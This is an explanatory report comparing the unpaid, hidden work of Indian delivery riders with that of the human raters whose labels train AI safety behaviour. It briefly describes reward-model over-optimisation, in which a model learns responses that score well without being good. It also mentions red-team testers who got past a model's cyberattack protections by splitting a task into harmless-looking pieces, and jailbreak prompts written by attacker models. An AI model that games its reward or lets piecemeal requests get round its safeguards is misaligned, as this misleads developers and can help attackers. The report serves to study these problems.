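# Invisible labour in Indian delivery work and in the human ratings behind AI safety training, and its effect on rating quality

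## Human ratings in safety training and the meaning of invisible labour

AI companies pay people, called raters, to judge what their models write, and use those judgements to train the models to be safe. A rater might read two answers to a question about drugs or self-harm and pick the better one. Raters are one kind of data worker, a term for people who produce, label, check or rate the material that AI systems learn from. Many jobs that people find through online platforms require work that the platform neither pays for nor records. Labour researchers call this invisible labour.

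If part of a rater's work is unpaid, hidden or unrecognised, are the ratings worse, and does that affect the model trained on them? Food delivery in India is a useful comparison because field researchers there have described unpaid waiting, tricks for meeting the app's requirements, and undocumented skill. Raters work under partly similar conditions, but what they produce is very different, because a rating can be used to train a model that millions of people use.

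No known study traces the effect of raters' working conditions through their ratings to the behaviour of a trained model. Researchers have measured parts of this process separately, in studies of delivery workers, annotators who label images and text, and people who rate model answers. Applying a finding from one group to another is an inference that may be wrong.

### Training on human feedback in three stages

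The best-known way to use human ratings to shape a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a standard three-stage recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

For example, a user writes that they are about to inject an illegal drug and asks what dose to take. Response A declines to name a dose, urges the user not to inject the drug and gives a helpline number. Response B also declines, but explains how to make the injection less dangerous. Reasonable people disagree about which response is safer.

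The first stage starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Lambert shows how one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, continued the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Given the question about the injection, a base model might just add similar questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on written examples of questions with good answers until it replies like an assistant.

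Raters come in at the second stage. They see A and B side by side and choose one, and each choice is recorded as a preference label for that prompt. Developers use a large set of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, which usually starts as a copy of the model from the first stage. It learns to give any response a single number for how good people would find it. If most raters chose A, and made similar choices on similar prompts, the reward model will tend to score bare refusals above refusals that come with practical advice. In its plain form the label records only the choice, so a rater who chose A after weighing both responses for five minutes leaves the same record as one who clicked on A because a timer was running out.

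The raters take no part in the third stage. The language model writes several responses to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. The reward model thus stands in for the raters on prompts they never saw. Because it is only a proxy for what people want, a language model trained too hard against it will produce responses that score well without being good. Lambert calls this over-optimisation, and developers counter it by limiting how far the language model may drift from its starting point.

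Fine-tuning on written examples teaches a model to reproduce similar text word by word, whereas RLHF teaches it which whole responses are better. According to Lambert, what a model learns through RLHF carries over to new subjects far better than what it learns from written examples. This is RLHF's great advantage, but mistakes presumably carry over too, so a habit raters have when judging answers about drugs could affect the model's answers on other subjects. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs of responses, so it still depends on the labels.

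All of this assumes that a label means what developers take it to mean. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that this involves assuming that each rater has a preference between the responses, that the task captures it, and that pooling answers recovers the truth where raters disagree. They accept this as a fair approximation when one response is plainly better than the other, but doubt it for contested judgements about values, which many safety questions involve. In tests on two sets of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, they found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

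That is a large effect for a change in whose ratings are counted, but it is an effect on the labels and does not explain why some people were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also write that time pressure encourages snap judgements, but they rely on earlier literature for that claim. The separate question that matters here is whether working conditions produce the inconsistency.

### Who does the judging in 2026

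RLHF is now one part of a longer process that developers call post-training. Another part, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs no rater because it uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Such a program cannot determine which of two responses is safer, so a person or a model has to judge.

People still do some of this work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection is the choice between A and B. Safety evaluation presumably includes scoring responses for harm, and adversarial testing means writing prompts that try to provoke a bad answer. Anthropic says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its wellness standards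 for crowd workers. It doesn't disclose pay rates, the number of workers, or how many of the training labels they supply. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports "no meaningful differences" in the corresponding part of the next system card, so the arrangement was probably still in place in November.

OpenAI's documents are less direct about human raters. The data and training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason before it answers, which lets it follow the company's written policies. The section does not mention paid raters, which is weak evidence that there are none. The *Safety overview* (2026) lists changes to "our grading during reinforcement learning" among the improvements in alignment, but does not specify who or what does the grading. People did contribute to the testing, since OpenAI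 took some of its hardest test requests from human red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its failures.

Models now do much of the attack writing that people used to do. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak tests (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals) from the output of attacker models such as GPT-Red. It also trains its models on such attacks, and it generated half of the test prompts with an attacker whose output was not in the training data, to see whether the resistance carried over to an unfamiliar attacker.

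Safety testing still uses human attackers. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, which spent roughly 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's protections against cyberattacks and sent more than 6,500 requests. The firm reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one consisted of finding and patching a flaw, which its policy allows, and that in the other ten the testers had split a task into pieces that were each permissible alone. Somebody had to decide whether those counted as failures, and the total depends on that decision.

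The same is true of the drug question, which is close to a real case. Anthropic tests its models on harmful requests in seven languages and reports how often the response gave no help towards the harm. Without the instructions that the company adds in its own app, the rate was 94.67% for Fable 5.1 and 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5, and most of the gap came from questions about illegal substances. In one test the model declined to name an injection dose but then gave specific details about making an injection safer. Many responses of this type discouraged drug use, but Anthropic's grading, which it describes as deliberately conservative, still flagged them for the procedural detail. Response B fails under that rule, but the same response might well pass under a rule that gave more weight to keeping drug users alive.

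Models have also taken over part of the human raters' job of choosing between responses. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method starts from a written statement of the values a model should have. TDWI (2026), an education and research organisation for data professionals, describes two phases. In the first, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against the statement and rewrites it, sometimes more than once, and the final versions become training examples. In the second, the model produces pairs of responses, and a separate model, instead of a human rater, decides which response in each pair fits the statement better.

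The method has changed since Anthropic began using it on Claude in 2023. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution and said that Claude now uses the document to write many kinds of training data, including model answers and "rankings of possible responses". Fortune (2026) described the approach as an alternative to "relying solely on human feedback", and the word "solely" is accurate, given what the company wrote about its crowd workers eight months later. Cost must be part of the reason for the shift. Lambert estimates that open research groups in the years after ChatGPT could not afford data budgets of around $100,000 to $1 million.

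To the extent that AI feedback has replaced human labels, raters' working conditions affect the finished model less than they did in 2022, because an AI judge has no unpaid waits between tasks and no rent to worry about. Those conditions still matter, because people remain at both ends of the automated process. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations, for example, policy experts on its staff write a specification for a fictional user, with a persona, aims and tactics. A Claude model plays that user, and each conversation is graded against a rubric. The experts then read transcripts in each subject area to understand the scores. These experts are employees, and nothing in the document suggests that they work under the conditions of a crowd platform.

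Ghafouri and colleagues extend their argument to every setting where human judgement is treated as the truth, including constitutional AI, red-teaming and model evaluation. If developers use a small set of human labels to check or tune an AI judge that then makes many decisions, each label may carry more weight than it did when people made all the comparisons. This last point is an inference from how the process works.

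### What counts as invisible labour

The definition used here comes from *Invisible Labor*, a 2016 book by Crain and co-authors, and Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021) quote it in full in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*. It covers "unpaid activities that occur within the context of paid employment". These activities meet an explicit or implied requirement of the employer, and workers depend on them to earn an income, to get or keep the job, or to get ahead. Employers, customers, the legal system and even the workers themselves often overlook or undervalue them. The traditional meaning, for which Toxtli and colleagues quote a 2017 definition by Hatton, is broader. It covers work to which culture, law or location gives a lower economic value, and housework is one of the most common examples.

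Toxtli and colleagues applied the idea of invisible labour to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for a fee. Their examples include looking for tasks, working out without help how to do them, and making sure that the payment arrives. They also describe another kind of invisibility, in which the public does not know that an AI service relies on human workers. The two are separate problems, because a company could tell the public about its raters and still not pay them for time spent looking for work.

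Researchers disagree about what counts as invisible labour, including whether reading a task's instructions does. Gray and Suri, whose book *Ghost Work* drew on interviews with crowd workers, say it does, while other researchers treat it as part of the paid task. Toxtli and colleagues recorded the time workers spent reading instructions but counted it as neither paid nor invisible labour, because they preferred to undercount. The disagreement matters for ratings because a rater choosing between A and B needs the instructions to know whether safety advice counts as help. A rater who skims them to save unpaid time may apply the wrong rule to every drug question in the batch.

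Invisible labour in delivery and in rating falls into three kinds, which organise everything that follows: unpaid time, workarounds and unrecognised skill.

Unpaid time is the plainest form of invisible labour and the closest to the definition by Crain and co-authors. It includes waiting, searching, unpaid training, and work on a task that expires before the worker can submit it. Unpaid time doesn't affect ratings directly, but it lowers a rater's hourly earnings. Raters may try to make up the loss by rushing through paid tasks, though whether they do needs evidence.

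Workarounds are what people do to meet the requirements of software or a performance score when those requirements differ from good work. Suppose a platform checks raters by comparing each one with the majority. A rater who privately prefers B, but expects most others to choose A, has a reason to choose A. Doing so is a hidden workaround that changes the label itself. Because the same score applies to everyone on the platform, these changes may all lean the same way, in which case adding more raters will not cancel them out.

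Unrecognised skill fits the definition less neatly, since a worker may use it during paid minutes but get no credit for it. A Hindi-speaking rater might know that a harmless-looking word in a prompt is local slang for a drug, and might explain this to colleagues who would have missed it. The label records only the rater's choice, not the knowledge needed to choose well, so a manager who sees only labels per hour has no reason to pay for that knowledge or leave time for it. Unlike the other two kinds of invisible labour, this one improves ratings, so the model is at risk when raters stop doing it.

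## What field studies found among Indian delivery workers

Swiggy and Zomato dominate restaurant delivery in India. Their riders log in to an app, wait for an order, ride to the restaurant, collect the food and take it to the customer, tapping the screen at each stage. The companies pay mainly for completed orders and add bonuses for reaching targets. Blinkit, a sister company of Zomato, runs a similar system for groceries, which riders collect from small neighbourhood warehouses. Zomato and Blinkit took on 310,000 delivery workers in the 2026 financial year, according to Business Today's *Zomato, Blinkit onboard 3.1 lakh delivery partners in FY26, says Deepinder Goyal* (2026). The figure comes from Zomato's founder and counts everyone who joined, though many may since have left.

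Most of the detailed accounts of the job come from small groups of riders who agreed to talk, and from academics who did the work themselves. In *Algorithmic Management of Workers through Food Delivery Platforms in India*, Hussain (2024) draws on 25 months of fieldwork in Hyderabad, including six months as a delivery worker, and concludes that the platforms behave more like employers than intermediaries.

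### Waiting and other time that earns nothing

The study closest to invisible labour also comes from Hyderabad. Suvarnapathaki, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *'The Boring and The Tedious'*, interviewed 14 workers who delivered for Swiggy, Zomato, Blinkit, the grocery company BigBasket and a few others. Four worked part-time. The other ten reported shifts of eight to 14 hours, and one had been in gig work for nine years.

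These workers estimated that they spent 25–30% of their active time waiting, or two and a half to three hours of a ten-hour shift. They waited at restaurants, where the order was often unfinished although the app had indicated it was ready. Between orders they waited for the app to assign the next one, sometimes in supposedly busy areas that turned out to be quiet. They also waited for customers to respond and for security guards to let them into housing complexes, and they had to phone when the address was wrong.

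The 25–30% figure is useful only as a rough estimate, because nobody timed the waits and bored people may well overestimate them. Suvarnapathaki and colleagues don't report how much the 14 estimates varied or whether "active time" includes meal breaks. They also used a convenience sample, meaning they interviewed whoever they could reach. Their paper includes a photograph of two participants waiting at a restaurant's takeout counter. If the researchers met many participants in such places, their sample will lean towards people who wait a lot, because riders who are always moving are hard to stop and interview.

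Suvarnapathaki and colleagues also count small, repetitive work on the phone as invisible labour. For each order, a rider reports reaching the restaurant, picking up the food and reaching the customer, and may have to photograph the delivery. Riders switch between the delivery app and Google Maps, which drains the battery, because the app's own navigation often lacks live traffic. They ring customers just before arriving and contact customer support about wrong addresses and cancellations. The researchers did not measure the time this takes, but they say it tires riders and can be dangerous on the road.

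Pay records from Delhi support the complaint that slow orders don't pay more. Sekharan, Kasliwal and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Volatility*, worked with a union of app workers to collect details of 41 Blinkit orders from the second half of 2025. The average order paid ₹48 (about $0.53) and covered 5 kilometres in 20 minutes, not counting any wait beforehand. When the researchers estimated how pay changed with distance and time together, it rose by ₹6.42 with each extra kilometre but didn't rise with extra minutes. By their formula, a 5-kilometre order pays about ₹48 whether it takes 20 minutes or 35.

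The estimated effect of time on pay is imprecise because it is based on only 41 orders. Fifteen extra minutes could plausibly increase the pay by ₹9 or reduce it by ₹10. But even ₹9 would be a quarter of what riders earned on average in 15 minutes on an order, so the conclusion holds up reasonably well.

One rider told the researchers that gated housing complexes locked their gates at night, which cut off access to main roads. The detour took much longer and the app recorded the extra distance, but the payout stayed the same. Others complained of climbing several floors for an order that paid ₹20. They said the company pays them to reach the location, not for the climb.

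### What an hour of delivery work pays

Unpaid waiting makes it hard to say what a rider earns per hour. A rider who makes ₹800 (an invented figure) in a ten-hour shift earns ₹80 for each hour logged in. If the rider spent 25% of the shift waiting, counting only the other seven and a half hours gives about ₹107 an hour. With 30% waiting, the rate is about ₹114. A company that leaves out waiting can therefore quote an hourly rate at least a third higher, though the rider still takes home ₹800.

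Which rate is fairer depends on what riders can do while they wait. Someone at home with the app open gives up little, and someone logged in to two companies' apps may take an order from one while waiting for the other. Someone standing outside a restaurant can't do much else. The lower figure seems to describe most full-time riders better, since they aren't really free to log out. One rider around Delhi told Raval and Jadhav (2019) that he would lose his bonus if he logged out a minute before his shift ended. Another said that the company rang anyone who logged off five minutes early and told them to log back in.

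Both rates also leave out expenses, which riders pay themselves because the companies treat them as independent contractors. The India Forum's *‘Twenty Rupees for Twenty Minutes’* (2025) is a first-person account by Kasim Saiyyad, a doctoral student who delivered food in Nagpur for two months. His first order paid ₹20, and he spent 20 minutes searching dark lanes for the house. He also went through the accounts of Vishal, a rider who worked ten-hour shifts and took in ₹14,000 a month. Fuel, repairs, phone costs and traffic fines came to ₹7,920. That left him ₹6,080, or roughly ₹200 a day and ₹20 an hour.

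These are one man's accounts, and a rider with a newer phone or a busier area would do better. But they show how much of the work the company doesn't see. For example, Vishal's wife washed his uniform twice a week. This is invisible labour in the older, broader sense, done by someone with no connection to the platform.

### How pay cuts lengthened the waits

Delivery work used to pay much better. For *Old Logics, New Technologies*, Singh, Garcia and Lindtner (2023) interviewed 13 riders in 2020, most of them in Bhopal, and analysed 82 news articles. Early on, riders got ₹35 an order and could earn a ₹150 bonus for completing ten orders in a day. The interviewees could then make ₹35,000 to ₹50,000 a month, far more than in their previous jobs.

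In the second half of 2019 Zomato cut the base rate to ₹25, with another ₹5 for a five-star rating, and then put new recruits on ₹15. In the summer of 2020 Zomato cut its rate to ₹12, and Swiggy cut its rate from ₹35 to ₹15. The Swiggy cut was about 57%. Singh and colleagues give it as 133%, which is how much higher the old rate was than the new one. At ₹15 a rider needed 24 orders to make the base pay that ten had brought at ₹35. Riders went on strike in cities across the country, but returned to work after about a week when they found the companies were blocking their accounts.

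The lower rates gave riders a reason to work longer and ride faster. At the same time, the companies hired more riders and withdrew discounts that had encouraged orders. Interviewees said the wait between orders grew, in some cases to several hours. A company that pays per order loses little by having too many riders logged in, and its customers get their food sooner. This incentive is inferred from the pay system, but it would help explain why riders in Hyderabad were still complaining years later that there were too many riders.

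The ₹5 rating bonus also created unpaid work. Farhan, a student who delivered part-time, said that when the app showed a ground-floor address but the customer wanted the food on the top floor, he climbed the stairs "because the customers give us a rating". In this case the customer got better service, but scores can also lead riders to give the company false information.

### Tapping "reached" early

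Delivery workers in Hyderabad commonly tapped "reached" before arriving at the restaurant or the customer's address. Suvarnapathaki and colleagues explain this as a way to avoid penalties for lateness, including when the restaurant or a badly mapped address had caused the delay.

Riders have good reason to fear penalties. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2025) interviewed 16 gig workers, including riders, drivers and electricians, and 21 other people, including platform executives and worker advocates. One of the 21 described a food delivery worker who lost ₹3,200 after a single customer complaint, which is more than half of what Vishal had left at the end of a month.

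Suppose the company allows ten minutes for the ride to a restaurant. A rider sets off at 7:00, gets stuck in traffic and arrives at 7:15, and the food is ready at 7:20. If the rider taps "reached" on arrival, the app logs a five-minute delay. If the rider taps at 7:10, while still in traffic, the app logs an on-time arrival. The customer gets the food at the same time either way.

However, the company's data are now wrong. They show a ten-minute ride and a ten-minute wait at the restaurant, when the ride took 15 minutes and the wait five. The data also no longer show that ten minutes was too short for the ride. If the company uses such data to set deadlines, the next rider will get the same ten minutes and have the same reason to tap early. Data from more deliveries wouldn't fix this, because riders have a reason to tap early and none to tap late, so the errors don't cancel out.

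How much damage this does in practice is unknown. Suvarnapathaki and colleagues call the tactic common but don't count how often riders use it, test whether it prevents penalties, or examine how the companies use the timings. Kumar and Narayanan report that platforms use location tracking to confirm that workers are at the pick-up and delivery points, so a company could discard a tap made a kilometre away, but one made just round the corner would be much harder to catch. Early taps also make the logged waits at restaurants longer than the real ones, so the logs are harder to use to check the workers' estimate that they wait for 25–30% of their time.

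Automated checks can also be wrong. Platforms ask workers for selfies to confirm their identity and uniform. One worker told Kumar and Narayanan that he had sent a selfie in the company T-shirt and received a penalty for not wearing it. Another said that a friend sometimes worked under his account and the selfie check didn't detect this. Meng, Shi and colleagues found in *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026) that couriers in China change their routes so that their movements look right on the customer's map.

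### Skill and help on the street

Interviews are a poor way to study skill, because people who are good at a job often can't explain how they do it. In *Fleeting Alliances and Frugal Collaboration in Piecework*, Shaikh, McGregor and colleagues (2024) instead used helmet-mounted cameras to follow six delivery workers in Pune, one of them a complete beginner, through a working day during the pandemic. They then analysed the recordings moment by moment.

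The app lays out delivery as a series of steps for one person, but the videos show riders who ran into trouble turning to whoever was nearby, such as another rider or a security guard, and solving the problem together. Shaikh and colleagues call these brief partnerships "fleeting alliances". Riders often learned or passed on practical tips in the process, so the partnerships could also help train newcomers.

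In Nagpur, Saiyyad spent a lot of time looking for "ghost kitchens", unmarked businesses inside residential buildings that cook only for delivery apps. A rider who has been to one before knows which lane and staircase to take. The app logs the faster pick-up but not the reason for it, and the next newcomer has to find the kitchen from the same vague directions or ask someone.

Kumar and Narayanan found that experienced workers also do some of the companies' training. Platforms train recruits with online videos, which most interviewees thought were useless to beginners or people unfamiliar with apps. These recruits relied on experienced workers for their first few weeks. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone paid the experienced workers for this.

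A change in pay can end such help. When Zomato put new recruits on a lower rate, riders on the old rate suspected that the app was giving the newcomers orders first. To test this, they waited alongside the lower-paid riders and found that they got nothing until all the lower-paid riders had an order. The theory didn't explain every case, since some riders on the old rate waited alone outside a restaurant and still got no order. They also couldn't see what else might affect who got an order. But they believed the theory, and Singh and colleagues report that some shut newcomers out of their groups and stopped sharing tips with them.

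Other researchers emphasise how lonely the job is. Seetharaman (2021) studied social isolation among delivery workers, whose solitary work at odd hours keeps them from friends and family. A rider in the study by Singh and colleagues said there was "barely any time to make friends", and that riders who met at restaurants mostly asked each other how many orders they had completed. This is consistent with the findings from Pune, because a rider can get brief help from a guard and still spend the day alone.

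Dealing with customers takes skill too. Riders greet people, judge their mood and calm them down when something has gone wrong. Kariveliparambil, Rasi and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten riders in a South Indian city district for *Invisible burdens of platform work*. The riders described struggling to stay polite while the app monitored them and, in many cases, while they were in persistent physical pain. A customer rating can't measure the effort of staying pleasant at the end of a 12-hour shift, though it may reflect whether the rider managed to.

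### Flexibility, income and the limits of small samples

The platforms describe the work more favourably. Some of Kumar and Narayanan's interviewees pointed out that certain apps show workers their earnings in real time, including bonuses for busy periods and bad weather. One argued that competition keeps companies reasonably open about pay, because workers who feel cheated will move to a rival. Companies also provide accident and medical insurance and run training programmes for workers and their children. Recruits can sign up by phone and start earning within hours, without missing a day's wages for an interview.

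Many workers value the income, and some like the work. Before joining a platform, the riders Singh and colleagues studied had been unemployed or had worked in shops, garages and call centres, under constant supervision and for low pay. Shahid, a Zomato rider, said that nobody forced him to work long hours and that he would otherwise have been bored at home. An electrician told Kumar and Narayanan that he had handed out visiting cards without finding work, but that through a platform he could now support his family and pay off his debt.

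The small studies may give too little weight to people like these. Singh and colleagues found their first interviewees through a labour collective and YouTube channels about delivery work, and Sekharan and colleagues worked with a union. Recruiting this way probably favours riders with complaints. The studies also largely miss women and people who left after a month. Kumar and Narayanan's study may have the opposite bias, since one of its two authors used to work for an Indian gig platform. A study of six or 14 people can show that a practice exists and why people do it, but not what share of riders do it.

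Even researchers who visit riders struggle to keep in touch with them. Sekharan and colleagues planned to track the same Blinkit workers' earnings over time, using screenshots that workers sent to a WhatsApp chatbot. But workers stopped replying, changed shifts or quit, and the team met new people at the same warehouses on every visit. It instead collected data on individual orders from anyone it could find, which is why its pay analysis covers so few orders.

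Two larger studies address flexibility, and together they make it unlikely that delivery is a casual sideline for most of the people who do it. For *'Lived Capitalisation'* (2025), Medappa interviewed 72 food delivery riders and 45 cab drivers at length in Bengaluru in 2019 and 2020. All but six of the 117 worked full-time. High early pay had encouraged them to take on loans and family commitments, which they struggled to meet when the companies cut rates. Medappa also cites a 2024 survey of more than 10,000 drivers and riders in eight cities, in which 91% of the food delivery workers worked full-time. Neither study measures waiting or early taps.

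The young rural migrants Saiyyad met liked the work because they could do it between farming seasons and then go home to their villages. Vishal and the other city riders had monthly rent and loan payments, so they couldn't take a season off. Bonuses also made it harder to work less, because they made up about a quarter of weekly earnings in the Blinkit data, and riders in Nagpur often had to work six to ten hours to qualify for them. Kumar and Narayanan propose that platforms offer their workers data labelling for AI systems as another source of income, including judging which of two model outputs is better.

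## Who does the rating, and how the work compares with delivery

In September 2025 Uber began trying out data labelling as a sideline for its Indian drivers. The pilot covers 12 cities, according to *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report by the Aapti Institute, a Bengaluru research organisation, for GIZ, Germany's development agency. Most of India's data workers instead get their work from an outsourcing company with an office or a website that hires freelancers. How they get their work affects whether they earn anything while waiting for tasks and whether they have anyone nearby to ask about a difficult case.

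### From the AI company to the rater

Suppose an AI company wants ratings for several thousand pairs of responses, including the two answers to the question about injecting a drug. It writes instructions on what counts as a safe answer and sends them with the pairs to a supplier, usually called a vendor. The vendor recruits raters, tests them, gives them a tool for recording their choices and pays them. It then checks some of the ratings and returns the batch to the company.

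Vendors sometimes subcontract the work to other vendors. Participants in a consultation on Africa for the GIZ report said that layers of subcontracting made it hard for workers to find out who was responsible for their wages or complaints. They also said that workers often didn't know what the data were for.

Outsiders know little about which vendors work for which AI companies. The Dutch research group SOMO searched press reports, union statements and company publications for Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 data vendors between them. Amazon had 18, and Google and Microsoft had 15 each. The real number is probably higher, because Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to name the annotation services they used. The list leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. It also covers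 every kind of data work, so it doesn't show which vendors have workers who rate model answers.

One of the chains leads to the outskirts of Delhi. Amazon's cloud marketplace recommends several labelling companies to its customers, including Cogito. Silva found that Amazon screens these companies for data security, but found no sign that it checks working conditions. Cogito's sister company, Anolytics, employs hundreds of annotators at two offices in Noida, which a reporter visited for ThePrint's *AI is creating lakhs of low-paying jobs in Gurugram, Noida*.

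Large clients have a lot of power over vendors. Silva reports that a single client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue. Appen, an Australian vendor, was getting about 30% of its revenue from Google when Google ended their contract in 2024. A year earlier, American workers on the Google project had won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it ended the contract for efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers. Other vendors may well have concluded that Appen lost the contract because of the pay rise, though the timing doesn't prove it.

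### Offices and websites

In an outsourcing office, staff work fixed shifts under a team leader. Annotators at Anolytics hand their phones to a guard when they arrive. They get 30 minutes for lunch, which the team leader times, and have Sundays off. Cogito's vice-president for marketing told ThePrint that the phone rule protects clients' confidential data. He also denied a worker's claim that the company dismisses anyone who takes three days' leave in a row.

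Some companies run such a team themselves. Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli (2024), in *Tracing the Displacement of Data Work in AI*, studied a Bengaluru start-up they call PriceWise, where about 20 analysts checked whether products listed by different online shops were the same. One of the researchers worked in the team for six weeks in 2021, remotely because of the pandemic. Team leaders assigned work and tracked its progress through a software tool. Each leader also had a deputy whose paid duties included mentoring newcomers, whereas experienced delivery riders seem to train newcomers without pay.

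A client can pay an outsourcing company for each finished item or for each worker it supplies. Paying by the item gives the vendor a direct reason to speed up the work, even when its staff are on fixed salaries. An annotator on ₹15,000 a month earns about ₹577 for each of 26 working days. If the client pays ₹4 a rating (an invented price), the vendor needs about 144 ratings a day to cover that salary, which allows three minutes and 20 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. If the client cuts the price to ₹3, the vendor needs about 192, and the time for each falls to two and a half minutes. The annotator earns the same salary but has less time to think about the drug question. Paying per worker removes this pressure, though the client may still set a daily target.

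Workers on freelance platforms sign up online and work from home. Scale AI, which runs the site Outlier, is one of the best-known companies of this kind, and Mercor and Turing recruit many of the specialists. Silva says crowdwork platforms hire people as independent contractors and typically pay them by the task, but only if the client approves the work. Scale AI told SOMO that its contractors choose when and how much they work, and that it has safeguards to keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage. Fairwork, a research project that scores platforms on their treatment of workers, has assessed four of the 30 vendors on SOMO's list. All four scored below five out of ten, and only two guaranteed the minimum wage. Scale AI considers the scoring too subjective.

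The distinction between office and platform work isn't always clear. Macgence, another labelling company in Noida, has 20 to 23 annotators in its office there and thousands working remotely. Microsoft runs its own task website, but outside vendors recruit the contractors who work on it.

### How many people do this work, and what they earn

Nobody has a reliable count of India's data workers. The official labour force survey uses a list of occupations from 2015, and an article in The Wire explains that the closest category is "data entry clerks", which includes people who prepare bills and operate photocopiers. That leaves estimates from industry, which differ widely:

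- Yashweer Singh (2026), in *How India's Labour Laws Fail To Protect Workers Behind AI Content Moderation*, gives an estimate of 70,000 annotators in 2021.
- The staffing company TeamLease, as cited in The Wire, estimated that in 2024 India had 20,000 full-time annotators, plus 50,000 freelancers on international platforms.
- The American company Scry AI puts the number in villages and small towns alone at 200,000 or more, according to The Star's *Rural India powers global AI models* (2026).

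The last two estimates probably cover different people, because together they imply that the rural workforce in early 2026 was almost three times as large as the national one had been in 2024. Someone who labels images at night and farms by day might appear in one estimate and not in the other. Forecasts of the industry's revenue are even further apart. India's software trade association, NASSCOM, expects more than $7 billion by 2030, while the market research firm Grand View Research expects $490 million. Different definitions of the market may explain part of the gap, but a fourteenfold difference is a good reason not to rely on either forecast.

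Pay figures are more specific, but each comes from one company or a few workers. Annotators at Anolytics told ThePrint they earned ₹10,000 to ₹15,000 a month, and one with four years' experience earned ₹17,000. NextWealth, which has offices in small towns in southern India, pays $275 to $550 a month, or roughly ₹25,000 to ₹50,000. That range seems to cover all its employees, so annotators may not earn the top of it.

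The Logical Indian cites a 2023 Fairwork study in which delivery and ride-hailing workers earned ₹15,000 to ₹20,000 a month. That is more than the pay in Noida, but riders buy their own fuel and often work longer hours. An annotator who works six eight-hour days a week for ₹10,000 to ₹15,000 a month earns about ₹48 to ₹72 an hour. Vishal, the rider in Nagpur, kept about ₹20 an hour after expenses. He is only one rider, but the comparison shows why monthly income is a poor guide to which job pays better.

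Some annotators value the work for more than the money. Chandmani Kerketta, who labels data at night from her village in Jharkhand, said the job had helped her finish her studies and help on the family farm. Amala Dhanapal, the first graduate in her family, said her job at NextWealth had given her more financial independence.

No known figure shows how many of these people rate model answers. The Indian workers in news reports mostly label images and video of things such as drones, road markings and cats. But raters could be numerous and still rarely appear in the press, because reporters can visit an office in Noida more easily than they can find a freelancer who works at home and may have signed a confidentiality agreement. Outlook Business' *Indians Behind The Global AI Boom Are Being Squeezed Out* reports that text has been the largest part of India's labelling market for several years,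 but text work includes much besides rating, such as marking whether a product review is positive. Reliable figures are also lacking for what Outlier, Mercor or Turing pay people in India.

### Less routine work and more specialists

Vikrant Kashyap, who lives in Ranchi, used to log in every morning, open a list of tasks and wait. He transcribed audio clips and labelled cars and pedestrians in video. He told Outlook Business that at first he could easily make ₹20,000 to ₹22,000 a month. Two years later similar work paid ₹17,000 to ₹19,000 at best, and on some days there was none. He left for a job as a computer operator at a local firm.

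The fall has two main causes. Models can now do the first round of labelling, which leaves less for people to do. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is examples generated by another model. Cogito's chief executive, Rohan Agrawal, told Outlook Business that simple labelling still exists but that prices have fallen. His company has moved towards much better-paid work that needs expertise, such as marking up X-rays and MRI scans.

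Arvind Jha, who runs an IT company that works on AI projects, told ThePrint that labelling jobs were "just growing and growing". He and Agrawal could both be right if more people are doing the work for less money. Prasanto Roy, a former NASSCOM vice-president, expects the number of jobs to fall as AI learns more. Jha's projects include recordings of Maithili, an Indian language for which developers may still need a lot of human help.

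More specialists would probably improve safety ratings. A doctor can tell whether Response B's advice on safer injecting is accurate, which most general raters can't. Better-paid raters may also feel less need to rush. However, medical training alone doesn't settle whether an AI model should give such advice to a stranger. A specialist who finds work through a freelance platform may also have the same kind of contract as everyone else there, with no guarantee of another task tomorrow.

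### Delivery and rating side by side

The table compares typical arrangements. Individual companies differ, and the columns on data work apply to annotators as well as raters.

| | Delivery rider | Office data worker | Freelance data worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of pay | Mostly per order, plus bonuses | Monthly salary, sometimes with bonuses | Usually per task, if the client approves |
| Employer | None, according to the platform | Outsourcing company or AI developer | None, according to the platform |
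| Who assigns work | App | Team leader, often through software | Website |
| Contact with colleagues | Outside restaurants and warehouses | In the office, with limits on breaks and phones | No shared workplace |
| Who sees the result | Customer, usually within the hour | Checkers, then the client | Checkers, then the client |

Freelancers are closest to riders in how they are paid and in their legal status. If unpaid waiting pushes riders to hurry, it could do the same to freelance raters. There is less reason to expect this among office staff, who earn their salary even when a batch arrives late, but they may still hurry for other reasons, such as bonuses tied to targets. The GIZ report describes data workers who could lose bonuses worth 50% to 70% of their total pay if they missed their targets. In the Blinkit data from Delhi, bonuses made up about a quarter of riders' earnings.

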